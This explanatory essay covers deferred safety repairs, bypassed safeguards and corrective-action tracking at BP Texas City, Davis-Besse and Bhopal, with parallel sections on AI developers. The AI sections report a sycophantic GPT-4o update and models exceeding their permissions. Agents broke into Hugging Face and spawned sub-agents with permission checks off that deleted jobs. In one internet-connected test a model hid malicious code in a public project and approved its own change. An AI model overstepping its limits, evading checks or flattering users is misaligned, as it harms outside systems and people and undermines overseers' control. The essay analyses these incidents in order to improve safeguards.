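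| January 2002 | Engineers building a flare for another unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough for this one too | A smaller pipe saved $150,000 |
| 2002–03 | An environmental project considered connecting the drum to a flare | The relief-valve study that this required didn't exist |

BP managers later said the 1997 work only replaced like with like, but the standard did not exempt such replacements. In 2002 the refinery manager answered the engineers' question by telling them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". He was under financial pressure and unsure what future regulations would require.

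The missing study should have established how much liquid and vapour the relief system had to handle. Federal rules required it, and by 2005 it was 13 years overdue, according to a press release from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007). Budget cuts had delayed it again, to the end of 2004. Postponing the study had also made it harder for the refinery to choose the repair. The environmental project's estimated cost then rose from $6 million to $89 million, and managers reduced the project to the work needed to meet a limit on benzene waste. A separate action to review the unit's relief valves had a target date of 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion.

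### Texas City: the cuts and the warnings

In 1999 BP's chief executive told the newly merged company to cut its 2001 cash costs to at least 25% below the 1998 level. The head of one BP refinery thought this was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make the full reduction. Texas City came close to the target within a year. It cut inspectors, maintenance staff, training and fire drills, and reduced capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by 45%. One operator instead of two now watched the control board for the unit that later exploded.

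A new director arrived in 2002 and found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline". With the agreement of managers in London, he ordered a study. The study found more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years, warned of a major accident, and recommended an extra $235 million for maintenance. After reading at least part of it, BP's vice president for refining asked how the site had got into such a poor state. According to the resulting analysis, dated 28 October 2002, the problems were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade". Total maintenance spending had fallen by 41% between 1992 and 1999. Eleven days before that analysis, the vice president had told the heads of BP's refineries that refining was in financial "crisis mode" and that they should curb spending.

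The warnings continued every year. In 2003 an internal assessment of maintenance found that staff hadn't carried out most of the agreed actions because of budget constraints. An audit that year criticised a "checkbook mentality", meaning that managers based spending on the money available rather than on the risks. The site director was disappointed that many of the findings had come up before.

Near the end of a maintenance shutdown, workers at a BP refinery found dangerously thin piping in one unit, but the refinery restarted the unit without repairing the piping. In March 2004 a pipe there ruptured and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. BP's investigators wrote that the site had created an environment in which people justified putting off repairs. Two more accidents that year killed three workers.

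BP responded by raising maintenance spending, and in 2003 the site proposed a five-year, $150 million programme. But the programme was mainly for docks, storage tanks and utilities, not for the units that processed flammable liquids. The company also ran a large campaign to make workers follow safety rules. The rate of ordinary injuries fell, and senior executives took this as a sign that the refinery was becoming safer. BP's vice president for refining safety said that executives considered intervening further at Texas City but didn't because the injury figures had improved.

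In July 2004 the site's managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that they were choosing to rely on people and procedures, where possible, instead of buying new hardware. They acknowledged that this left a shrinking margin for human error. This is the closest thing to a formal risk acceptance in the Board's account, because identifiable managers gave a reason and admitted a danger. But they were describing a general strategy and didn't mention the drum. Amoco's engineering standards required approval for any exception involving equipment like the drum, and the Board found no evidence that the refinery had ever asked for it.

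The refinery made over $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other BP refinery. Late that year, BP's refining leaders asked for another 25% cut in the 2005 budget. The refinery's manager argued that the cut was too deep, and they reversed less than half of it. In February 2005 he and his colleagues showed two vice presidents slides about the previous year's deaths, the condition of the equipment and a survey of more than 1,000 employees. The consultants who ran the survey had found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The site asked for $41 million of the cut to be restored, but not until the 2006 budget.

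The findings had reached people who could pay for repairs. The 2002 study went to executives in London, and at least one executive member of BP's board received the audits and studies. The rest of the board may have known much less. The safety reports compiled for the board and senior executives left out the three major accidents of 2004.

On 15 March 2005 the refinery's safety plan listed a fatal accident at the site in the next 12 to 18 months as a key risk. Eight days later, operators restarted the unit after maintenance, although managers knew that the tower's level gauge and other instruments were faulty. The operators filled the tower to 158 feet, far above the normal level of about 6.5 feet. The relief valves opened, and 7,600 gallons of flammable liquid came out of the top of the stack in under two minutes. An idling truck's engine probably ignited the vapour. All 15 people who died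 were in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum.

### Was BP right that budgets weren't the cause?

BP accepted that the accident was preventable but disputed the role of budget decisions. In a written reply to PBS NewsHour's *Cost cutting led to BP refinery fire report concludes*, the company said its own investigation had not identified them as "a critical factor or immediate cause". EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) paraphrases a BP spokesman as making the larger claim that the investigation had not identified them as root causes. An immediate cause is something that happened on the day, such as an operator leaving a valve shut, while a root cause explains why the plant was in a condition where that could kill people. BP's written reply could therefore be accurate even if budget cuts were a root cause.

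The investigation's own findings weaken even the narrower claim. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006), it listed four critical factors: the overfilled tower, the failure to follow startup procedures, the people and trailers too close to the unit, and the design of the drum. It also found that BP could apparently have connected the tower to a flare efficiently in 1995, 1997 or 2002, and that doing so would probably have made the accident much less severe. The refinery manager turned down the 2002 connection partly to save money, which helped to leave in place a drum design that BP itself later called a critical factor.

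BP also said, through a spokesman quoted in *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* (Snow, 2006), that maintenance spending at Texas City had risen 40% in five years and was above the industry average per barrel. But spending that fell by 41% and then rose by 40% would still be about 17% below where it started, even before adjusting for inflation. This is only a rough check, because the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

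Carolyn Merritt, the Board's chairman, told Congress that most of the increase in spending between 2000 and 2004 went to environmental projects and emergencies rather than long-standing equipment problems, and that part of the 2005 cut went ahead (Merritt, 2007, *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*). Above-average spending doesn't prove that a plant is in good condition. DuPont also spent more than the best companies, yet its plants ran less of the time. In 2004 Texas City's managers treated their high spending mainly as a gap to close and aimed to cut it by 25%.

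BP has a better case on other points. Moving the trailers away from the drum would have cost very little, and opening the drain valve on the tower would have cost nothing. The refinery's hazard analyses hadn't identified that liquid could overflow from the tower and out of the stack, so nobody can say that managers calculated the cost of that exact accident and accepted the risk. Much of the decline had also happened under Amoco. When the Board published its final report, BP declared its "strong disagreement" with many of the findings but didn't elaborate (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

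BP's own 2002 analysis linked budget cuts to decay more than two years before the explosion, so the case against the $150,000 saving doesn't rest only on hindsight. The company later set aside $1.6 billion for compensation. Paying $150,000 to avoid a loss of that size would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance by about 1 in 10,700. The full connection would have cost more than the larger pipe, so it would have needed to reduce the chance by more than that. Budgets weren't the only cause, but there is strong evidence that they were one.

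### Davis-Besse: a postponed inspection

A company that postpones an inspection also delays finding out how large the risk is. In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most at risk of cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor lid to inspect those tubes by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant stopped for refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February. In return, the company took precautions such as lowering the reactor's temperature slightly, which slows the growth of cracks.

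In March 2002 workers found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to carry the load, was holding back the high-pressure water. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed shut for two years.

This postponement had an end date, interim measures and the regulator's agreement, but it still left a damaged reactor running for weeks. The NRC's staff were weighing the danger from cracked tubes, and the interim measures did nothing about a hole in the lid. The staff also relied partly on what FirstEnergy had told them about earlier inspections, which turned out to be misleading. In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the decision was driven largely by a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman rejected that criticism. Either way, a regulator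 that agrees to delay an inspection should ask what the worst plausible finding would be and whether the interim measures would help with it.

### GPT-4o: numbers against testers' doubts

AI developers make a similar decision when they prepare to release a model. They may have found a hazard that nobody has repaired, or only suspect one, with the release days away.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and could encourage their anger, doubts or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company explained its decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

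Before the release, the update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and didn't specifically report sycophancy, which OpenAI had no test for. OpenAI released the update because of the positive test results and user feedback, and later wrote that this was the wrong call.

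OpenAI's decision to release the update was less reckless than it looks now. If a developer held back every update that seemed odd to someone, it would release very little. Unlike an explosion, the update could also be reversed within about a day by returning users to the old version. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and withdrawing the update didn't undo any harm from advice ChatGPT had already given.

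OpenAI could have postponed the release for a week and built a test for whatever was bothering the testers. If their concern had proved groundless, the company would have lost a week on an update that few customers were waiting for. The users' approval was also weak evidence against this fault, because people often like flattery. OpenAI said it would in future treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was people's judgement rather than a measurement.

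### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Cancelling the release is a form of stopping until the repair is complete, but it stops only the public release. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models, as well as other work in which they used tools, for example to run code or browse the web. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. The pause matters more for this hazard than the cancelled release, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests.

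Confidence is a loose condition for restarting, because the same people could become confident sooner under pressure to catch up, without any new evidence. OpenAI could instead set a test in advance and let people outside the training team run it. For example, the test could require that no more than one of 10,000 attempts to get the model to exceed its limits succeeds.

OpenAI made the two decisions in very different circumstances, so they don't establish that it learned from GPT-4o. In 2025 it had vague doubts about an irritating and sometimes harmful style. In 2026 it had test results about a model that might break into other people's computers, and the company's agents had done so only two months earlier. Two decisions are also too few to establish how the company will decide when the evidence is unclear and the public isn't watching.

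### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

A developer can try to avoid making these decisions under pressure by committing in advance to what it will do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and on risk reports, such as the August 2026 report.

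Such a condition would make no sense at a chemical plant, where emptying a tank with a rusty relief valve protects the operators beside it whether or not a competitor is running with a rusty valve. The argument for Anthropic's condition, and for the similar clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is that holding back prevents less harm if competitors carry on.

Suppose three developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one will is about 3%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, it falls to about 2%. But if its customers and staff move to the other two, and the extra money and haste raise each one's chance to 1.6%, the total is about 3.2%, slightly higher than before the pause. If all three pause, nearly all the risk goes away for as long as the pause lasts.

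The decision therefore depends on how competitors would react, which nobody knows. A developer that wants to continue has a reason to assume the worst about their reaction. It also has to judge for itself whether its lead is significant. An unconditional commitment is cruder and could be a mistake in the second case above, but outsiders can easily check whether the company has kept it. The new condition is hardest to satisfy when the race is close, which is also when developers are most likely to rush their safety work.

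Anthropic has since slowed some work without the old commitment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators but didn't promise to slow down on its own, so the February change still stands.

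## Keeping safeguards working while a repair waits

The inspector who tested the rusty relief valve recommended keeping the tank below 6 bar until the plant fits a new valve. This is an interim measure, and some interim measures are much more dependable than others.

Emptying the tank would be the surest protection. *Remembering Bhopal* (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2014) quotes the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz as saying that "what you don't have can't leak". If the plant needs the tank, it could fit a second relief valve, or a switch that cuts off the feed when the pressure gets too high. It could also keep people away from the tank. An accident would be just as likely, but fewer people would get hurt. Moving the trailers at Texas City would have had the same effect.

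The weakest option is to tell operators to be careful. If they have to read the pressure gauge every 15 minutes, an eight-week delay means 5,376 readings, nearly all of them normal, and somebody will miss a few. Instructions also get lost. If the 6 bar limit exists only in an email, an operator who comes back from leave may fill the tank to 10 bar. It would be safer for an engineer to set the limit in the control system.

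### Rules for a bypass

A plant sometimes has to switch off a safeguard that works. Suppose the tank also has an automatic shutdown that cuts off the feed at 9 bar. A technician who wants to test its sensor without stopping the unit has to bypass it, so a ban on all bypasses would mean less testing. Six rules keep the danger under control:

- Somebody who doesn't run the unit gives permission in writing. A shift supervisor with an output target would otherwise be approving his own shortcut.
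- One named person is responsible for switching the shutdown back on.
- A substitute does the same job in the meantime, such as a second operator who watches the pressure and can cut off the feed by hand.
- The permission expires after a few hours. A technician who needs longer has to restore the shutdown or ask someone more senior.
- A register in the control room lists every bypass in force, so that the next shift knows what isn't working.
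- The plant limits how many bypasses can run at once, particularly on the same tank.

These rules can fail if approval is too slow. If permission for a ten-minute test takes two days, a technician may connect a wire across the switch without telling anyone. The plant could let a supervisor from another unit approve short bypasses immediately, provided an engineer reviews them the next morning.

The register also gives managers an early sign of trouble. If 30 of the 40 bypasses it lists have expired, staff are not taking the dates seriously. But it can list only the bypasses that people know about. If a mechanic closes the pipe below a relief valve to work on the valve and forgets to reopen it, the valve is bypassed but the register has no record of it. Staff will find that mistake only by checking the valve and its pipe.

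### What each safeguard is worth

Suppose another tank develops a dangerous pressure fault once in ten years. It has three safeguards, and each fails one time in ten when the plant needs it. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10), so the fault causes an accident once in 10,000 years on average. Every bypass takes away a factor of ten:

| Safeguards switched on | Average time between accidents |
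|---|---|
| Three | 10,000 years |
| Two | 1,000 years |
| One | 100 years |
| None | 10 years |

Switching off one safeguard adds nine expected accidents per 10,000 years, and switching off another while the first is still off adds 90 more. An engineer who approves requests one at a time can easily miss this, because the second request looks just like the first. This is why the number of safeguards switched off at once should be limited.

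The risk also grows with the length of the bypass. A month with two safeguards off is as dangerous as 100 months, or more than eight years, of normal running.

### Why real safeguards fail together

The figure of 10,000 years is usually too optimistic, because safeguards share things such as a power supply, a pipe, a maintenance crew or a budget. Suppose a power cut disables all three safeguards 1% of the time. They then fail together about 1.1% of the time instead of 0.1%, and an accident happens about once in 900 years. Adding a fourth safeguard on the same power supply would improve this only to about once in 990 years, while giving one of the original three its own battery would improve it to about once in 5,000 years.

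Safeguards can also break without anyone noticing. Suppose an alarm develops a hidden fault once every five years on average, and the plant repairs it as soon as a test finds the fault. With a test every year, the alarm is out of order about 9% of the time. With a test every four years, it is out of order about 31% of the time. If an overworked crew goes from testing three such safeguards every year to testing them every four years, the chance that all three are out of order at once becomes more than 35 times as high.

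More frequent tests can therefore serve as an interim measure. Testing the alarm every month would cut the share of time it is out of order to below 1%. That improvement would roughly make up for losing a relief valve that works nine times out of ten.

### Bhopal: the warnings

Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary ran a pesticide plant in Bhopal that made and stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid. MIC reacts with water, giving off heat and carbon dioxide. In a closed tank, the heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat. This runaway reaction continues until the liquid boils and the pressure forces the relief valve open.

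In May 1982 three engineers from the American parent company surveyed the plant. They saw no imminent danger but warned that equipment failure, operating mistakes or poor maintenance could release toxic material from the MIC unit and its storage area. They also criticised the maintenance of safety valves and instruments, the lack of fixed water sprays in several areas and high staff turnover. Workers were cleaning filters without first blocking the connected pipes with a solid plate, so a leaking valve could expose them.

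The subsidiary drew up an action plan and sent the parent company progress reports. By June 1984 it had reported that nearly all the points were dealt with. Union Carbide has since maintained that the plant corrected everything before the accident and that none of the points were related to it. Loss Prevention Bulletin, a journal of the British-based Institution of Chemical Engineers, states that the parent company did not follow up on the recommendations. These accounts could both be accurate if head office collected reports of repairs without sending anyone to inspect the repairs.

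According to India's official explanation of the accident, workers washed out a filter without putting in a solid plate, and the water ran through the pipes to the MIC tank. If that is right, workers were still doing what the survey had criticised two and a half years earlier.

The company had other warnings. Union leaders raised safety concerns and the company fired them, and a local journalist, Raj Keswani, wrote repeatedly about dangers at the site. In September 1984 a team that had audited Union Carbide's own MIC plant in Institute, West Virginia, warned that a runaway reaction could happen in a storage tank there and doubted that the staff would respond quickly enough to prevent a disaster.

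The company didn't send this warning to Bhopal, where a runaway reaction happened less than three months later. The warning was relevant there because it concerned what MIC might do in a tank, and Bhopal stored large amounts of MIC in tanks. A company can reasonably keep a finding local if it concerns equipment that only one plant has.

### Bhopal: a repair that created a new hazard

By late 1984, several temporary solutions at the Bhopal plant had become permanent. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) traces how one led to another.

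Union Carbide's standards required stainless steel for equipment that handled MIC. Carbon steel rusts, and rust makes MIC turn into a solid that clogs pipes and stops valves from closing properly. To save money, the Bhopal plant used carbon steel for the pipes that carried vapour away from the storage tanks. Its engineers considered this acceptable because a constant flow of nitrogen kept moist air out of the pipes. The nitrogen was already there to prevent a fire in the tanks.

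Soon after the unit started up, the plant stopped using the pumps that moved MIC from the tanks to the pesticide unit, presumably because they were unreliable, and pushed the liquid out with nitrogen pressure instead. Operators had to raise the pressure in a tank from about 0.14 bar above atmospheric pressure to about 1 bar, which they could do only by closing the tank's vent valve. This interrupted the flow of nitrogen through the pipes. Moist air got in, the pipes rusted, and the solid built up.

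The plant cleared the solid by washing the pipes with water. It now routinely used water near a chemical that reacts violently with it, and relied on workers to isolate the tanks properly every time.

Each change solved a real problem. But the nitrogen had come to protect against both fire and rust, and nobody seems to have considered the rust when operators started closing the vent valve. A bypass permit could have revealed this oversight by requiring someone to list every hazard the nitrogen flow protected against and find another safeguard for each.

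Bloch and Vaughen had to infer why the plant abandoned the pumps, but they have firmer evidence for what followed. They quote a 1985 report by India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, which found that staff had accepted the blockages and the cleaning with water as routine. Court documents also described corroded, choked pipes and leaking valves.

The last production run ended on 22 October 1984. The vent pipes were so clogged that the equipment purifying the MIC had flooded, and the final batch contained between 12% and 16% chloroform, against a limit of 0.5%. This batch went into Tank 610. The tank then couldn't hold enough pressure for operators to push the liquid out, probably because its vent valve no longer sealed. As a result, the plant couldn't use up the MIC, which would have removed the hazard. The tank stayed without positive nitrogen pressure for six weeks.

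### Bhopal: the safeguards on the night

On the night of 2 December, about a tonne of water reached the MIC in Tank 610. The plant had several safeguards that should have slowed the reaction or dealt with the gas.

| Safeguard | Its purpose | State on the night |
|---|---|---|
| A half-empty tank | Limit how much MIC could escape | At least 70% full |
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC cold, so that it reacts slowly | Shut down |
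| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | Not running continuously |
| Flare | Burn escaping gas | Disconnected, with a section of pipe removed for maintenance |
| Water spray | Absorb leaking gas | Too low to reach the top of the vent stack |
| Warning to residents | Tell people how to protect themselves | No alarm or emergency plan outside the site |

About 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped. It killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands.

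Loss Prevention Bulletin argues that working safeguards would have made a large difference. With refrigeration and reliable temperature gauges, the operators might have had time to prevent the release. The flare could have greatly reduced or even prevented the consequences, and the scrubber would have made the release less severe. Advising residents would have cost almost nothing, and many might have survived by staying indoors with a wet cloth over the nose and mouth, or by leaving across the wind rather than with it.

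The refrigeration, scrubber and flare all failed because of the plant's cost-cutting, which included a programme of deep cuts in 1983. Local managers also underestimated the danger of the full tank of MIC that remained after the unit that made it had stopped.

Accounts differ on when and why the refrigeration stopped. According to a diagram in *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, taken from the campaign site bhopal.org, it was shut off in June 1984 to save money, and the coolant went to other plants. The *Journal of Petroleum Technology* article on Bhopal attributes the stoppage to leaking pump seals. Bloch and Vaughen, who work mainly from Union Carbide's 1985 and 1988 reports, also describe the circulation pumps as unreliable.

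The evidence therefore better supports pump trouble as the immediate reason. Money may still have been a factor, because a plant willing to pay can repair its pumps. June is a plausible date, but the campaign diagram alone is weak evidence for it. If the diagram is right about the coolant, the operators couldn't have restarted the refrigeration in an emergency, so the safeguard would have been removed rather than temporarily bypassed.

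### Bhopal: how the water got in

Union Carbide blamed sabotage. Arthur D. Little, the consulting firm it hired to investigate, concluded that a disgruntled worker had connected a water hose directly to the tank. The evidence was circumstantial and included a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running, altered log sheets and a commotion during a tea break. Everyone who had been on shift disputed the conclusion.

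Weaknesses in the official explanation give the sabotage account some support. Water from the filter would have had to climb seven metres and travel about 150 metres to the tank. Critics argue that the pressure was too low and that closed valves blocked the route. When investigators drilled into the connecting pipe two months later, they found no water. But nobody knows which valves the workers had opened, and the runaway reaction could have blown the water out of the pipe, or the water could have leaked out.

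Another theory is that water and other contaminants seeped into the tank during the six weeks when it had no nitrogen pressure. A second is that a worker trying to restore the pressure may have connected a water hose by mistake instead of a nitrogen hose. Sceptics of the second theory reply that the hoses had different colours and fittings. Loss Prevention Bulletin answers that people make such mistakes anyway, as British drivers put the wrong fuel in their cars an estimated 150,000 times a year.

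Bloch and Vaughen suggest a similar explanation. To get MIC out of Tank 610, workers first had to clean the blocked vent valve. If someone flushed it with water while the next valve was also leaking, the water would have run into the tank. That would explain a hose near the tank even if nobody meant harm, so even strong evidence of a direct hose connection wouldn't establish sabotage.

It is probably too late to settle whether someone deliberately let water into the tank at Bhopal. Union Carbide argued in 1985 that no safety system can protect against deliberate malicious acts. This is a fair argument about keeping water out of the tank, since a determined employee can get past most barriers. It is a much weaker explanation of the deaths, because refrigeration, a scrubber and a flare would have worked the same way whoever let the water in.

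### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with this protection in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on its human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to the models and judge their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

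The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking dangerous requests and the system from recording them. This shared cause was especially serious because it removed both the safeguard and the evidence that it was missing. Staff who checked the logs would have found no flagged requests from these platforms, just as they would have if the classifiers had been working and nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

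The checks on the contractors were also weak. Outside vendors vetted them, and many couldn't have screened out even someone who wanted to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance in red-teaming, where people try to get dangerous answers out of a model. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than just rate a fixed set of answers.

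Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations, so it could look back. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read what people had written during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms.
- 378 came from red-teaming exercises.
- 62 came from other work.

Staff read all 62 of the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have helped with either legitimate research or a weapon.

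The result is reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about red-teamers, even though Anthropic had named red-teaming as a likely route for an attacker. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged ones, staff read only about 8% of them. Finding no misuse in 30 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 35 cases among the 378. A malicious red-teamer would also be hard to spot, because asking for dangerous material was part of the job. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have been a small task for a company with this much at stake.

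Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the reasoning is that a would-be attacker needs repeated help over several weeks. thezvi disputes this in his commentary on the same report, arguing that an attacker may be stuck on only one step, which a single conversation might solve. The risk depends on what the attacker already knows, so short conversations are safer on average but can still be dangerous.

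The company also concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps that it didn't know about. It had already learned of a second problem on the same platforms, but only because an outsider tipped it off in April 2026. A few contractors had used a flaw to get an access key for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key had given access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

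### Correcting the February rating

Anthropic raised one of its February 2026 ratings from "very low" to "low" because of this gap. That rating covers the risk of its models helping someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, and is separate from the misalignment rating.

The February report had a subsection on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards. But Anthropic hadn't considered misuse through the human-feedback platforms, where an attacker wouldn't have needed a jailbreak because there was no classifier to get past.

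Anthropic corrected its rating even though it had found no clear misuse. It was right to do so, just as an engineer who had promised 10,000 years between accidents, and then learned that two of the three safeguards had been off, would have to change the figure to 100 years even if the tank had never burst. Few people outside Anthropic could have discovered the mistake in the rating.

### Known and unknown bypasses

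At Bhopal, people had deliberately shut down the refrigeration and removed the flare's pipe. Someone knew about each bypass, so a single register listing them all could have made the danger obvious. A limit on the number of bypasses would have forced the plant to restore a safeguard or get rid of the methyl isocyanate.

A register wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because nobody knew about the gap. The company could have found it by sending a harmless test message, which the classifiers always block, through every platform each day and alerting staff if the message got through. The gap would then have lasted about a day instead of eleven months. Anthropic could also have compared the number of exchanges on each platform with the number the classifiers had checked. Either test would have to run separately from the setting that controls the classifiers, or the same mistake could disable it too.

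The gap came from a setting that somebody had created on purpose for internal work, and it then applied to 50,000 outsiders. An expiry date could have caught this. If such a setting lapsed every 30 days, somebody would have to renew it and state which traffic it should cover.

Anthropic had similar trouble with old instructions that nobody had revisited. As ai.rud.is recounts, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover any of them. Staff found out when one of these agents deleted many other computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from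 skipping the checks.

Developers often use monitoring in place of a missing safeguard, but its value depends on how much it covers. At the time of the August report, Anthropic's main monitor reviewed a quarter of the potentially high-impact actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models use tools. If that 0.2% was chosen at random, a single dangerous action would have had a 1 in 500 chance of being reviewed, and the chance of the monitor reviewing at least one of 100 such actions would have been only about 18%. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most internal use of its leading models as agents.

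### Testing a model with its safeguards off

Developers also switch off safeguards on purpose to measure what a model can do. If a classifier blocks every hacking request, testers learn about the classifier but not how much damage the model could do if someone got round it. Switching safeguards off is therefore often necessary, but it is also dangerous, because hacking tests reward a model for persistence and for finding ways round obstacles, and testers may run them thousands of times.

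The break-in at Hugging Face and the intrusions by Claude models all happened during tests of this kind. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When a partner got the configuration wrong, nothing else stopped the models from reaching real systems.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to commit to several substitute safeguards. By default, the test should run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access, and testers should verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape the sandbox before testing begins, under close supervision and with the internet disconnected. The instructions should tell the model what it must not do, because a statement about its environment, such as "you do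 not have internet access", may be false. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning and actions throughout and end the test if the model goes beyond its limits.

Testers should also check that the task is possible. A model that can't reach its target may look for another way to succeed and attack something outside the test.

Some tests need internet access, so they run without isolation as well as without classifiers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately ran one hacking challenge on the live internet with several models. ai.rud.is reports that 10 of the 122 runs led to actions against real targets. In the most serious case, a model tried to hide malicious code in a public software project and used a second account to approve its own change.

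A record of such an action helps an investigation but comes too late to protect the people who run the software. If a test has to use the internet, the monitor should be able to block an action before the model carries it out. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts in its own tests, then ends the task and alerts a person. For outside tests that need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted targets. If they can't, the test should wait, because both of its main safeguards would be off with no dependable substitute.

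## Tracking a finding until the repair is verified

A substitute safeguard should be temporary, so somebody has to keep checking that the real repair is progressing. Most plants do this with a register, which lists findings and gives each corrective action an owner, a due date and a status. For the rusty relief valve, a good register would also include the original due date, every extension and who approved it, the 6 bar limit that protects the operators in the meantime, and the bench test the new valve must pass before anyone closes the finding.

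### A register with 95% of its actions closed

Suppose an audit of the invented plant led to 100 corrective actions, and this is the position a year later:

| Severity | Actions | Closed | Closed without a test | Overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Medium | 25 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Serious | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 95 | 35 | 5 |

The site manager can truthfully tell head office that the plant has closed 95% of its actions, even though all five serious ones, including replacing the relief valve, are overdue. Putting up a missing sign takes ten minutes and replacing the valve means stopping the tank unit, so a manager whose bonus depends on the closure rate will start with the signs. If the auditors had found another 100 missing signs and the plant had put them all up, the rate would have risen to 97.5%, but the tank would be no safer.

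Head office would learn more from the number of overdue actions at each level of severity and the age of the oldest one. A manager can manipulate these figures too, by giving all five serious actions new due dates, which would clear the last column in an afternoon. The register should therefore keep the original dates and count the extensions. One extension may only mean that a supplier was late, but a valve repair on its fourth due date probably hasn't been firmly scheduled.

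Of the 95 closed actions, 35 were closed without a test. Some don't need one, since anyone can see whether a sign is up. But if a supervisor closed "repair the alarm" when he ordered the parts, the register lists a repair that may not have happened. Head office could send an engineer from another site to check ten closed actions at random. If three of those repairs don't work, probably nearly 30 of the 95 don't, although with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about one in 15 to two in three.

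The next audit is another check on whether repairs worked. If the auditors find a fault that the plant had recorded as closed, either the repair failed or the cause is still there, as when acid vapour that rusted the old valve also rusts the new one. A rise in repeat findings may just mean that the auditors looked harder, and a plant can have none because nobody rechecked its repairs. The number of repeat findings is therefore useful only if auditors deliberately retest old repairs.

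### Two sets of rules for following up

The American process-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires a chemical plant to document its response to each audit finding, document the correction, and keep its two most recent audit reports. An inspector can compare the two reports to see which findings recurred.

The rule requires a prompt response to an audit finding but doesn't set a deadline for correcting the problem. It also doesn't require anyone independent to check the repair, so the manager who put off replacing a valve can be the same person who records that the new valve works.

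The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's quality-assurance requirements set a stricter rule for American nuclear plants. The operator must promptly identify and correct anything that could undermine the quality of safety equipment. For significant problems, it must also find the cause, act to prevent a recurrence, and report all this to the appropriate managers. Plants meet the requirement with corrective action programmes, in which any worker can file a report and a group of managers rates it. The commission's inspectors regularly pick reports and check what happened to them.

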